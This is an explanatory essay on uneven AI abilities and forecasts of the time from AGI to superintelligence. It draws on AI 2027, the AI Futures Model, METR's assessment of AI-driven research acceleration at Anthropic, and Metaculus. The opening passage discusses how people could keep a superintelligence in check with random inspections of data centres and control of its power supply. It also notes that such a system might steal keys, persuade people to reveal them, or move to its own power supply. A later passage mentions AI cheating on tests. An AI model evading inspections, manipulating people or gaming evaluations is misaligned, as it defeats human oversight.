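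Computational hardness is more useful to people when they can make a problem that is easy for them and hard for everyone else. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer testing a billion billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, while somebody with the key could read the message immediately. Approximation doesn't help, because with a good cipher an almost correct key is no better than a random one. Arbital accepts that an advanced agent might do no better than a person on a problem like this, with one solution hidden among useless alternatives. But nobody has proved that practical ciphers have no shortcut, and a superintelligence might find it easier to steal the key or persuade someone to reveal it.

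People can also exploit what a superintelligence doesn't know, even if it reasons better than they do. Someone who has counted the coins in a jar can give a more accurate number than a superintelligence that has only seen the jar from outside. Random choices can create the same kind of advantage. If inspectors roll a ten-sided die each morning and visit a data centre whenever it lands on one, the system there can't predict their visits. If it misbehaved every day for 20 days, it would have about a 12% chance of avoiding a visit. The inspectors would still have to recognise the misbehaviour when they saw it.

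Every system needs energy, but people can exploit that need only while they control the supply. If a superintelligence ran on its own solar panels and batteries instead of the public grid, someone would have to reach the panels to cut off its power.

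## Whether AI that does AI research would close its own gaps quickly

On most definitions a superintelligence has fewer gaps than the first AGI, so many gaps would have to close between the two milestones. People do most of the work of closing gaps today. If AI systems took over the research, they might close the gaps much faster, or they might mainly get better at what they could already do. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to be "enduring", but allow that a sufficiently advanced system may, by definition, be able to "eliminate any relative skill deficits". This is less informative than it sounds, because a system that still had deficits would not count as sufficiently advanced. Morris and colleagues don't say how long it would take to build one that qualified.

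### A model with two abilities

Suppose an AI has only two abilities, AI research and negotiation, and the median person scores 0 on both. The AI passes the floor test for AGI when both scores reach 0, and it becomes a superintelligence when both reach 10. Its research score passed 10 some time ago, but it has only just become an AGI because its negotiation score has only now reached 0.

| How negotiation improves after AGI | Time from AGI to superintelligence |
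|---|---|
| 1 unit a year | 10 years |
| 1 unit in the first year, then twice as much each year | about 3.4 years |
| 10 units a year | 1 year |
| A single idea lifts it from below 0 to above 10 | almost none |

The research score doesn't directly affect any of these times. It could rise from 10 to 1,000 without superintelligence arriving any sooner, unless better research made negotiation improve faster. The time between the first AGI and the first superintelligence therefore depends on how much strength in research can speed up improvement in the weakest ability.

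With more than two abilities, the last one to reach 10 sets the date, and it may not be the one that starts lowest. An ability at 0 that grows by 10 units a year needs one year, while an ability at 6 that grows by one unit a year needs four. (If superintelligence requires only "virtually all" abilities to reach 10, one that never improved might not delay it at all.)

### Self-improvement can start before AGI

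A system doesn't need human-level ability at everything to do AI research. It could write and test the code for its successor while negotiating worse than most people. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described roughly this progression: AI first becomes very good at programming, then works more independently and eventually makes discoveries. The sample may lean towards people who take the idea seriously, since only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part and some had published on the subject.

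In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also think AI research may be automated before most other work, because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and is the work AI companies know best. Morris and colleagues add that engineering limits the pace of much machine-learning research, so a system excellent at coding could speed it up even if its research ideas were poor.

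In the two-ability model, suppose the AI's research score is already above 10, while its negotiation score is −5 and rising by one unit a year. Suppose also that AI research can make the negotiation score rise ten times faster.

| When the tenfold speed-up starts | AGI by the floor test | Superintelligence | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | in 5 years | in 15 years | 10 years |
| When the AI passes the floor test | in 5 years | in 6 years | 1 year |
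| Now | in 6 months | in 18 months | 1 year |

An early start makes both milestones arrive sooner without shortening the time between them. Under a test of average ability, this AI already counts as an AGI, so the transition to superintelligence was under way before the speed-up began.

Until AI can do all of the research, people can do the rest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a large set of tasks that can't fully replace one another. If AI can do a share *α* of the tasks, and *L* human researchers do the others, the most research they can produce together is

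$$\bar{R} = L\,(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where *σ* measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, AI that could do half the tasks could multiply research output by up to about 6, and AI that could do nine-tenths could multiply it by up to about 370. Reaching these limits would take unlimited computing power.

In this model, if the number of computers and researchers stays fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if two things improve fast enough. AI has to take over the remaining tasks, or those tasks will hold up progress. It also has to become more efficient, producing more research per unit of computing power, or the same computing power will be spread over more and more tasks. The slower of the two improvements limits the rate of progress. Each has a rate of return, the number of times it doubles when total research to date doubles,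 and both returns must exceed one. From recent trends, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for taking over tasks (with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress accelerated without limit in 49% of simulations. Efficiency was the slower of the two in 80%, which suggests that AI research may be limited more by the computing power it needs than by the tasks AI can't do.

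That conclusion depends on the human share of the work continuing to shrink. Tadepalli measures this decline with METR's time horizons, which come from software and research tasks. The last tasks to automate may be quite different. If AI could never do the final 5%, research could still grow to about 2,200 times its human-only level, but the acceleration would eventually stop. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments.

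Even a runaway acceleration in AI research might not close every gap. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it became superhuman in general.

### Why effort goes to the weakest ability

One weak ability can limit the value of all the others. In the ten-step job described earlier, nine steps are reliable and one succeeds only 10% of the time. Perfecting the nine good steps would raise the completion rate only from 9% to 10%, while improving the bad one to 50% would raise it to about 46%. A company, or an AI doing its research, would therefore do best to work on the bad step.

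Ethan Mollick, who writes One Useful Thing, calls such a weakness a "reverse salient". He takes the term from the historian Thomas Hughes, who noticed that progress in building electrical systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem. Mollick thinks AI companies concentrate on these problems, and that solving one can make a whole set of uses possible. For more than a year, language models could plan a good slide presentation but couldn't make an attractive one, because they had to build each slide with code. Once Google had an image model that could draw legible text, its software could produce each slide as a picture. Models also improved quickly at mathematics after it became an obvious obstacle.

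Genewein and colleagues describe AI systems improving themselves through better designs, reusable data and specialisation. An AI could use any of these to work on a reverse salient. If it negotiated badly, for example, it could redesign the part of its network that caused the trouble. It could also play both sides of a million practice negotiations and train its successor on the best ones. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go in a similar way, by learning from its own games without any change to its design. Or the AI could train a specialist to negotiate for it.

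This might not close every gap. An AI that practises negotiating against itself might learn to negotiate only with systems like itself, and a similar problem is one suspected cause of the flaw in Go programs. The AI may also lack an ability that the research itself requires. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists research taste and the choice of problems among the abilities that current systems lack, and acknowledges that people can provide these for a while. But the work then goes only as fast as those people can judge it.

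Companies also focus on fixing flaws that cause losses they notice, so a flaw like KataGo's, which did users no harm until somebody attacked it, can last longer than gaps that annoy customers. An AI could search for such flaws in itself, but the search would use computing power that could go to work with immediate benefits.

The gaps that remain may be harder to close than those already closed. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. But they argue that an AI company could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by moving computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones, whereas training human researchers takes years. The extra AI researchers would help with any gap that more thinking can close.

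### If one idea is missing

Gaps would close fastest through a single discovery. Current models have read far more than any person, work faster and can take in a long document at once. If all they lack to be AGI is the ability to keep learning from experience, and somebody works out how to add it, the first system with that ability would also have every strength of earlier models. It might be the most capable system in the world even if it were a mediocre learner.

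If no new idea is needed, larger models and better training should close the remaining gaps gradually. This could still happen quickly, but the last ability would pass through intermediate levels that people could observe. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the standard methods won't reach AGI without additions. Candidate additions include much longer or unlimited context, better working memory, learning that continues after release, and sound decision-making in changing situations.

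Several candidates make a single leap less likely but don't rule it out. If companies added four missing ingredients a year apart, the first three would have had one to three years to improve before the fourth arrived. The size of the last jump would depend on how well the fourth ingredient worked when it was first added.

New methods often work poorly at first. Developers usually try them on small models before paying for a large one, and partial substitutes tend to appear before the method itself. For example, the notes and adapters that helped GPT-6 Astra play unfamiliar games are partial substitutes for memory, so a proper long-term memory would improve on something that already existed. But a company that found a promising method would already have the computers, data and software to apply it on a huge scale, and could go from a crude version to a good one within a few training runs.

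A system that can learn from experience still needs the experience. If it takes 1,000 hours of practice to become a good negotiator, one copy needs six weeks of continuous work. A thousand copies could do the practice in an hour, but only if they could combine what they had learned and if later hours didn't depend on lessons from earlier ones.

The two milestones would nearly coincide only if the idea lifted the weakest ability far beyond human level when all the others were already there. An idea that took learning from −5 to +1 would create an AGI with superhuman strengths, but in the two-ability model, gaining the remaining nine units could still take years.

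### Abilities with no quick test

Genewein and colleagues use the term "Evaluation Problem" for the lack of tests that are fast, detailed, general and still reliable once a system surpasses people. Training strengthens whatever raises a score, so an ability is hard to improve without a good way to score it. They think self-improvement could stall or go wrong if tests don't improve as fast as the systems do.

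Improvement is faster to measure in programming than in negotiation. To detect a rise in success from 50% to 55% with reasonable confidence, a researcher needs about 1,600 attempts by each version of an AI. A computer can run 1,600 programs and check their output in minutes. Finding out whether 1,600 contracts were good deals could take years, because some bad terms matter only when something goes wrong.

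Chan and colleagues explain recent progress in mathematics and coding partly by this difference, since models in those fields can learn from whether their attempts succeed. AI research has a similar advantage, because an AI can change a training program and observe whether the result improves. In biology and many other fields, feedback is slower, noisier or more expensive. The survey of recursive self-improvement reports that models trained on their own output with no outside signal tend to get worse, so an AI can't solve this problem just by producing more practice material.

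Faster research may therefore widen the gaps between an AI's capabilities before it narrows them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the potential gain from AI's research ability separately from the part that reaches the next system. Even highly automated research can improve the next system only slightly if its outputs fail evaluation, can't run safely or are never built into that system.

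Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways to get better tests. AI could write them, for instance by having one system set problems for another or making systems compete. Researchers could also set open-ended goals such as scientific progress, but success would be rare and the system would learn little from each attempt. AI-written tests may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote them, and a system under pressure to score well may cheat instead of improving.

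The problem should be less severe below human level, because people can act as judges. They can recognise a naive negotiator and explain what it did wrong, even if this is slow and expensive. They are much less able to tell which of two superhuman negotiators is better. A weak ability could therefore reach human level quickly and then improve more slowly. If negotiation rose from −5 to 0 at ten units a year and then continued at one unit a year, AGI would arrive in six months and superintelligence ten years after that.

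Weaknesses that people can exploit may be easier to test for than other gaps, because an attack either works or fails. A company could let its AI practise against simulated thieves and use the amount of money they steal as a training score. As with KataGo, though, the training may not stop new attacks.

### Waiting for the physical world

Some improvements depend on experiments that faster thinking can't shorten. If twelve experiments each take a month and each depends on the result of the one before, the series takes a year, even if an AI can design each experiment in a second. Genewein and colleagues mention chemical reactions, the movement of heavy objects and complex living organisms as limits on the pace.

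Genewein and colleagues discuss an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form new ones from raw observation. They doubt that a model trained on as much text as a current one, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity. If the barrier is real, AI could match people across existing fields fairly quickly, but then need years of experiments to go much further. However, nobody has shown that the barrier exists, and they think large groups of AGIs might get far past human level even if each member were limited by it.

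AI research also has delays. Chan and colleagues say that a training run can take three months or more, so a gap that needed five full runs in succession could take 15 months or more to close. Companies can often avoid a full run by giving an existing model extra training, and more efficient methods would shorten the remaining runs. AI could also run experiments in parallel, use simulations or choose better hypotheses. For example, if better hypotheses reduced a series of twelve month-long experiments to three, the work would take three months instead of a year.

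The physical gap is still large. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. This gap may not delay superintelligence, because most definitions cover only mental work, but it could prolong an AI's dependence on people.

### Whether abilities compete for training

Training effort that goes into one ability may come at the expense of another. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, turn this idea into a theorem. Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces its errors. For each ability, Shu and Wei measure how far a step points in the direction that would improve that ability, and divide the result by the total for all abilities. This gives the ability's share of the step. Adding up its shares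 over the whole of training, with bigger steps counting for more, gives a weight *W*, and the weights of all *m* abilities add up to the training budget *B*:

$$W_1 + W_2 + \dots + W_m = B$$

Apart from small errors, each ability's gain *G* then lies between two multiples of its weight:

$$\alpha W_i \le G_i \le \beta W_i$$

With a fixed budget, giving one ability more weight leaves less for the others and lowers the minimum gain the theorem guarantees them.

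The guarantee covers only the minimum gain, so an ability could gain more even when its share of the budget falls. Suppose the budget is 100, *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 2. If two abilities get 50 each, each gains between 25 and 100. If the first gets 70 and the second 30, the second gains between 15 and 60. Its guaranteed minimum is lower, but it could gain 60 with the smaller share when it would have gained only 25 with the larger one.

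The shares also add up to one by definition. If a better method made every step improve both abilities twice as much, neither share would change. Falling shares therefore don't prove that two abilities are competing, because an ability's share can fall even when the ability improves as much as before.

The budget is also unlikely to stay fixed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If the budget grew from 100 to 400 while an ability's share fell from 50% to 20%, the amount devoted to it would still rise from 50 to 80.

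Shu and Wei qualify the theorem with a result about coupling between abilities. Training one ability also improves another if the two need similar changes, and worsens it if those changes conflict. Learning to program might help with mathematics, for example. The theorem leaves out these effects and assumes that training never harms any ability it covers, so it could understate or overstate real conflicts. The paper is purely theoretical, and its results depend on how one divides up a system's abilities.

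Its most useful prediction is that a larger model trained on the same narrow objective will still have uneven abilities, but that training on a separate objective for a neglected ability can restore it. An AI that did AI research could write such objectives itself if it could score the ability. Finding a way to score it may then be a harder obstacle to overcome than the training budget.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue more broadly that limited resources favour specialists. They think an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry probably won't match a specialist at either task. One reason is "negative transfer", in which learning one task can make a system worse at another. They also cite the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no single learning method is best for every possible problem.

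The theorem has little bearing on these gaps, because a superintelligence has to beat people only at the things people do, which are a tiny fraction of all possible problems. A different specialist program might beat it at each task, and it could still be better than any human at all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that one system can contain specialists and send each request to the part of its network best suited to it, and that engineers can combine separate specialist models.

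One proposal is to measure AI by how fast it learns new skills instead of by how many it already has. By that measure, a superhuman system might have thousands of gaps at any moment and close each one when it needed to. If it could learn to negotiate in an afternoon, then once it noticed that it lacked the skill, a person would have only a few hours left to exploit its inexperience.

### New abilities bring new gaps

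Mollick expects every leap forward to leave new gaps where people are still needed. In a sense, such a gap can exist before the leap. A gullible AI that can't spend money can't lose any to a swindler, but its poor judgment of suppliers starts to matter once it becomes good enough to run a company's accounts.

Most of these edges may also move above human level. Mollick describes a picture by Tomas Pueyo in which AI stays uneven as it grows, but even its weakest abilities eventually become better than any person's. Such a system could keep developing new gaps relative to its own strengths without being worse than people at anything. Mollick is sceptical, because AI without permanent memory may never be able to do everything people can.

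*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends repeating any test that AI has failed whenever a new model comes out, because new models can often do tasks that the previous generation couldn't. The same advice applies to tests that AI has passed, since an update can reopen an old gap.

Faster research would probably create gaps faster as well as close them faster. If ten new gaps appear each year and each lasts a year, about ten are open at any time. If AI makes everything happen ten times faster, a hundred appear each year and each lasts about five weeks, so about ten are still open at any time. Someone looking for a weakness would have as many to find as before, but would have five weeks instead of a year to find and exploit each one.

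## How long the passage from AGI to superintelligence might take

Forecasts of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, range from a few months to several decades. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and they also define the start and end of takeoff differently.

### Where the clock starts and stops

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. In a detailed 2023 model, Tom Davidson defined takeoff as the time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. His median estimate was about three years. Davidson's takeoff ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, so the two can't be compared directly.

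The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years. The group uses a chain of milestones:

| Milestone | What the system can do | Gaps it could still have |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace an AI company's whole coding staff | Anything outside programming, including choosing which experiments to run |
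| Superhuman AI researcher | Replace all of the company's human researchers | Anything AI research doesn't need |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Beat the best researcher by twice the margin by which the best beats the median one | Anything AI research doesn't need |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | A few exceptions |
| Superintelligence | Beat the best people by twice the margin by which they beat the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | A few exceptions |

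The first three milestones concern a single occupation, so an AI could reach all of them and still be as gullible as the AI shopkeeper that made up its own bank account number.

The chain doesn't include AGI in the sense of a system that matches the median person at most tasks. In its forecast plots, the AI Futures Project uses "AGI" to mean top-expert-dominating AI, a far higher bar. A system could match the median person years before that, so the time from the group's "AGI" to superintelligence would leave out the period when an AI's weaknesses are probably worst.

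The group's models are also of little help in estimating how quickly a persistent gap would close. They calculate how good AI gets at AI research and then convert this, very roughly, into general ability. In terms of the two-ability model from the previous section, the group assumes that negotiating ability rises with research ability and doesn't model whether it would.

### 118 years of research in ten months

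Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, explain how they estimated the length of takeoff for *AI 2027*. They guessed how long human researchers would need for each step of takeoff without AI's help or more computing power for training. They then divided each estimate by the speed-up from AI, which they call the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means that researchers using AI make as much algorithmic progress in one week as they would otherwise make in five.

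Kokotajlo and Lifland's first step runs from a "superhuman coder", a stricter version of the automated coder, to a superhuman AI researcher. Using 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 copies of the superhuman coder for each of its human researchers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, since nobody is good at predicting which skills will be hard for machines. Otherwise, they thought people would need about four years to build one, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years. Two years might be enough if the missing skills only required new training exercises. It would take about five years if those exercises needed much more computing power, or if the problem required new science.

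The multiplier is 5 at the start of the step. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to choose them. By the end of the step, when AI can do the best researcher's whole job, the multiplier is 25.

At a constant multiplier of 5, four years of human research would take 9.6 months. At a constant 25, it would take about two. Suppose instead that the multiplier grows by the same percentage with each unit of progress. If people would need *H* years and the multiplier rises from *m*₀ to *m*₁, the time in years is

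$$T = \frac{H}{m_0}\cdot\frac{1-m_0/m_1}{\ln(m_1/m_0)} = \frac{4}{5}\cdot\frac{0.8}{\ln 5} \approx 0.40$$

This is a little under five months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation gave a median of 0.3 years, which is lower mainly because of the 15% chance that the step takes no time. Four forecasters at the company FutureSearch gave a longer combined median of 0.55 years.

Halving both multipliers doubles the time. The table applies the same formula to all three steps, using Kokotajlo and Lifland's median guesses:

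| Step | Human-only time | Multiplier | Time with AI | Time with half the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months | 9.5 months |
| Superhuman researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months | 7.1 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months | 3.8 months |
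| **Total** | **118 years** | | **10.3 months** | **20.5 months** |

The full simulation gave a median of about a year, with enormous uncertainty. The 80% range for how long humans alone would need to complete the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years. If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence would run from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

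Even with half the speed-up, the median guesses give a takeoff of less than two years. Whether the multiplier keeps growing matters far more. If it stayed at 5, the 118 years of research would take almost 24 years.

The multiplier also has to grow quickly. The time humans alone would need rises almost fivefold from each step to the next, because the easy improvements run out. If each milestone only tripled the multiplier, from 5 to 15, 45 and 135, the three steps would take about 6, 9 and 15 months, so takeoff would slow down and last two and a half years. The acceleration in *AI 2027* therefore depends on a guess that better AI speeds up research by more than the research gets harder. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from.

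### Whether each doubling takes longer than the last

The group replaced this method in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which divides AI research into coding and "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The new model also includes growth in computing power, which the old one held fixed.

The two can be compared by asking how long it takes to double the speed-up from AI. Suppose the first doubling takes a time *d*, and each later one takes *b* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

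$$T_n = d\,\frac{1-b^n}{1-b}$$

The median guesses in *AI 2027* imply a *b* of about 0.7. Ten doublings would then take only 3.2 times as long as the first, and an infinite number would take 3.3 times as long. In the median case of the December model, if only research taste improves, *b* is 1.2, and ten doublings would take 26 times as long as the first.

The doublings got faster in 38% of the new model's simulations, and 17% of the simulations were at least as explosive as the *AI 2027* median. The new model's results differ from the old model's mostly because research taste improves more slowly in the new one. The group based its new estimate of that rate on how fast AI had passed through the human range on other measures.

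A *b* above 1 doesn't stop takeoff, because computing power and coding keep improving too. With the settings preferred by Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, the model gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three. His own forecasts were 30% and 60%, which put his median between one and three years. He went higher than the model mainly because AI might also automate chip design and production, which the model leaves out.

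The group's forecasts for the start of takeoff moved earlier during 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a way to estimate when an automated coder will arrive, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the part of the speed-up above 1 was doubling every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would correspond to full automation. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an automated coder in about May 2028. Extrapolating company revenue and METR's time horizons gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this encouraging because he had guessed the parameters before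 calculating the results.

The August version made takeoff itself somewhat slower, because it took into account that a company has to train a model before it benefits from better software. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought real research might involve further delays that simple models leave out, so in a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI. He also shortened many of the longest takeoffs, because AI would probably help make more chips. All the August forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

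### What METR found inside Anthropic

Until late 2026, forecasters had to rely mostly on surveys and guesses to estimate how much AI speeds up AI research. The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

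The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

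The 1.9 estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Lorica points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's own cautions. The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration.

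Estimates of the pace also depend heavily on unreleased models that outsiders can't test. These models make it much harder to believe that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who looked only at released models could argue for that explanation.

Before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish defends this by saying the details could help others go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion, quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked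 out. Should they be?* (2026), objected that the report "is missing too much". The complaint is reasonable, since nobody outside the two organisations can check the most important step in the argument, that AI caused the faster progress.

Employees using the most capable internal model gave a much higher estimate in informal polls, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity is not the same as the pace of a whole company.

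These numbers allow a rough check on *AI 2027*, which assumed that making coding 100 times as fast would make algorithmic progress 5 times as fast. If the relationship is a power law, a 12-fold gain in productivity should make algorithmic progress about 2.4 times as fast. But METR measured progress from all causes, including computing power. If algorithms and computing power each account for half of normal progress, and AI speeds up only the algorithmic half, total progress would be about 1.7 times as fast as without AI.

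METR's estimates imply almost exactly that, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. The match is partly luck, because the same calculation would predict a speed-up of 1.3 if employees were really only four times as productive. Still, the measurement gives no reason to think the first multiplier in *AI 2027* was far too high.

It reveals little about the later multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000, which do most to shorten the takeoff. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, and according to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic's ratings suggest that this is changing quickly. They put the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, although the company used its own models to make them. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the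 next 12 months, but it wasn't confident and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

### The forecasts after METR's report

Five days after METR's report came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which moved their forecasts much earlier. They had not expected AI to be speeding up progress by 1.7 times so soon. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given this less than a 4% chance by November 2026. The speedup put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, they had judged that it was moving at only 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

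They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Their individual estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Anyone at the upper end of that range must expect the step from a superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI to take only months.

They got these dates from several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
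|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation ratings | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods draw on Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If the company's staff overrate their AI, or if its models are better at tests than at real research, several of the estimates will all be too early. The first row also depends on assumptions about earlier progress. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the model's dates moved later.

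For the rest of takeoff, they mention a simple model by Davidson. It predicts superintelligence in around a year if there is a software-only singularity, in which better software alone keeps progress accelerating. Most of the disagreement is about whether such a singularity would happen, and its chance has to be estimated separately. Research taste alone produced one in well under half of the simulations in the group's own December model.

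Others who took METR's report seriously drew milder conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. According to Mother Jones, even most people who fear extreme risks from AI expect them in a few years, not a few months.

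Naam disputes the starting point and makes the same criticism of *AI 2027* as of METR's chart. His evidence and METR's could both be right. AI might double the pace of improvement on well-defined tasks while people still handle the messy parts of research. That would weaken the short forecasts, which depend on AI taking over the messy parts too.

### What forecasters and researchers expect

People with no model of their own have made forecasts too. casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who have updated their answers ever since:

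| Date | 25% chance of less than | Median | 25% chance of more than | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 12.1 months | 42.2 months | 141.6 months | 283 |
| July 2025 | 8.2 months | 29.9 months | 120 months | 320 |
| October 2025 | 9.5 months | 32.8 months | 135 months | 332 |
| October 2026 | 8.5 months | 28.1 months | 117 months | 357 |

The median on casens's question fell by almost a third between November 2024 and July 2025, and has moved little since. It was 32.6 months in October 2025, two days before the forecast in the table. The uncertainty has barely shrunk. Forecasters think the passage is about as likely to take less than nine months as it is to take nearly ten years or more. In July 2025, Metaculus also showed a 12% chance that it would take over 50 years. None of these forecasts takes account of METR's November 2026 report.

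Metaculus defines "weak" AGI by a short list of tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game, so a system with severe gaps could pass. We should therefore expect the interval between weak AGI and superintelligence to be longer than one that starts with an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything.

But the site's forecasts don't fit together well. In October 2026, the median date on Metaculus for weakly general AI was September 2027. Adding 28.1 months gives superintelligence in January 2030, yet the median for the first "general AI system", which has to pass harder tests, was November 2030. Taken literally, these forecasts put superintelligence ten months before general AI. The mismatch was much larger a year earlier, when the median for general AI was June 2033, about three years after the implied date for superintelligence. Medians of different questions don't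 have to add up, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, the mismatch is a good reason not to read much into a change of a few months.

A related Metaculus question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), asks about a superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions. The median forecast was 19.1 months in February 2025 and 22.4 months that October, about ten months less than the October median for superintelligence in general. The two groups of forecasters therefore seem to expect AI to be superhuman at answering questions for most of a year before it is superhuman at everything else.

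AI researchers have given much longer estimates. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of human-level machine intelligence, which leaves a 40% chance that it would take longer. The survey counted those 30 years from a very late point, when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers and so would have no gaps relative to people. It also came before most of the recent progress in AI, and people who build AI systems aren't necessarily good at forecasting them.

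### The case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion. He mainly argues that research gets harder as a field advances, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Chipmaking, where the number of researchers has grown 18-fold, is an example. Self-improving AI would face the same problem, so each improvement would have to add enough research ability to make up for the greater difficulty of the next one. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, for example at chess.

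An intelligence explosion requires growth to keep accelerating through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad thinks that anyone who predicts something so unusual needs strong evidence for it, so he doesn't have to prove that progress would slow down. One year of faster progress at one company is not nearly enough evidence.

The numbers in *AI 2027* show how much this objection could matter. Without AI's help, people would need 118 years to go from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. If the speed-up stayed at 1.7 times, about the level that METR's estimates imply, the same research would take almost 70 years. These figures hold computing power fixed, so the research would probably take less time in practice. But the ten-month and 70-year forecasts use the same estimate of how much research is left, and differ only in how much AI speeds it up.

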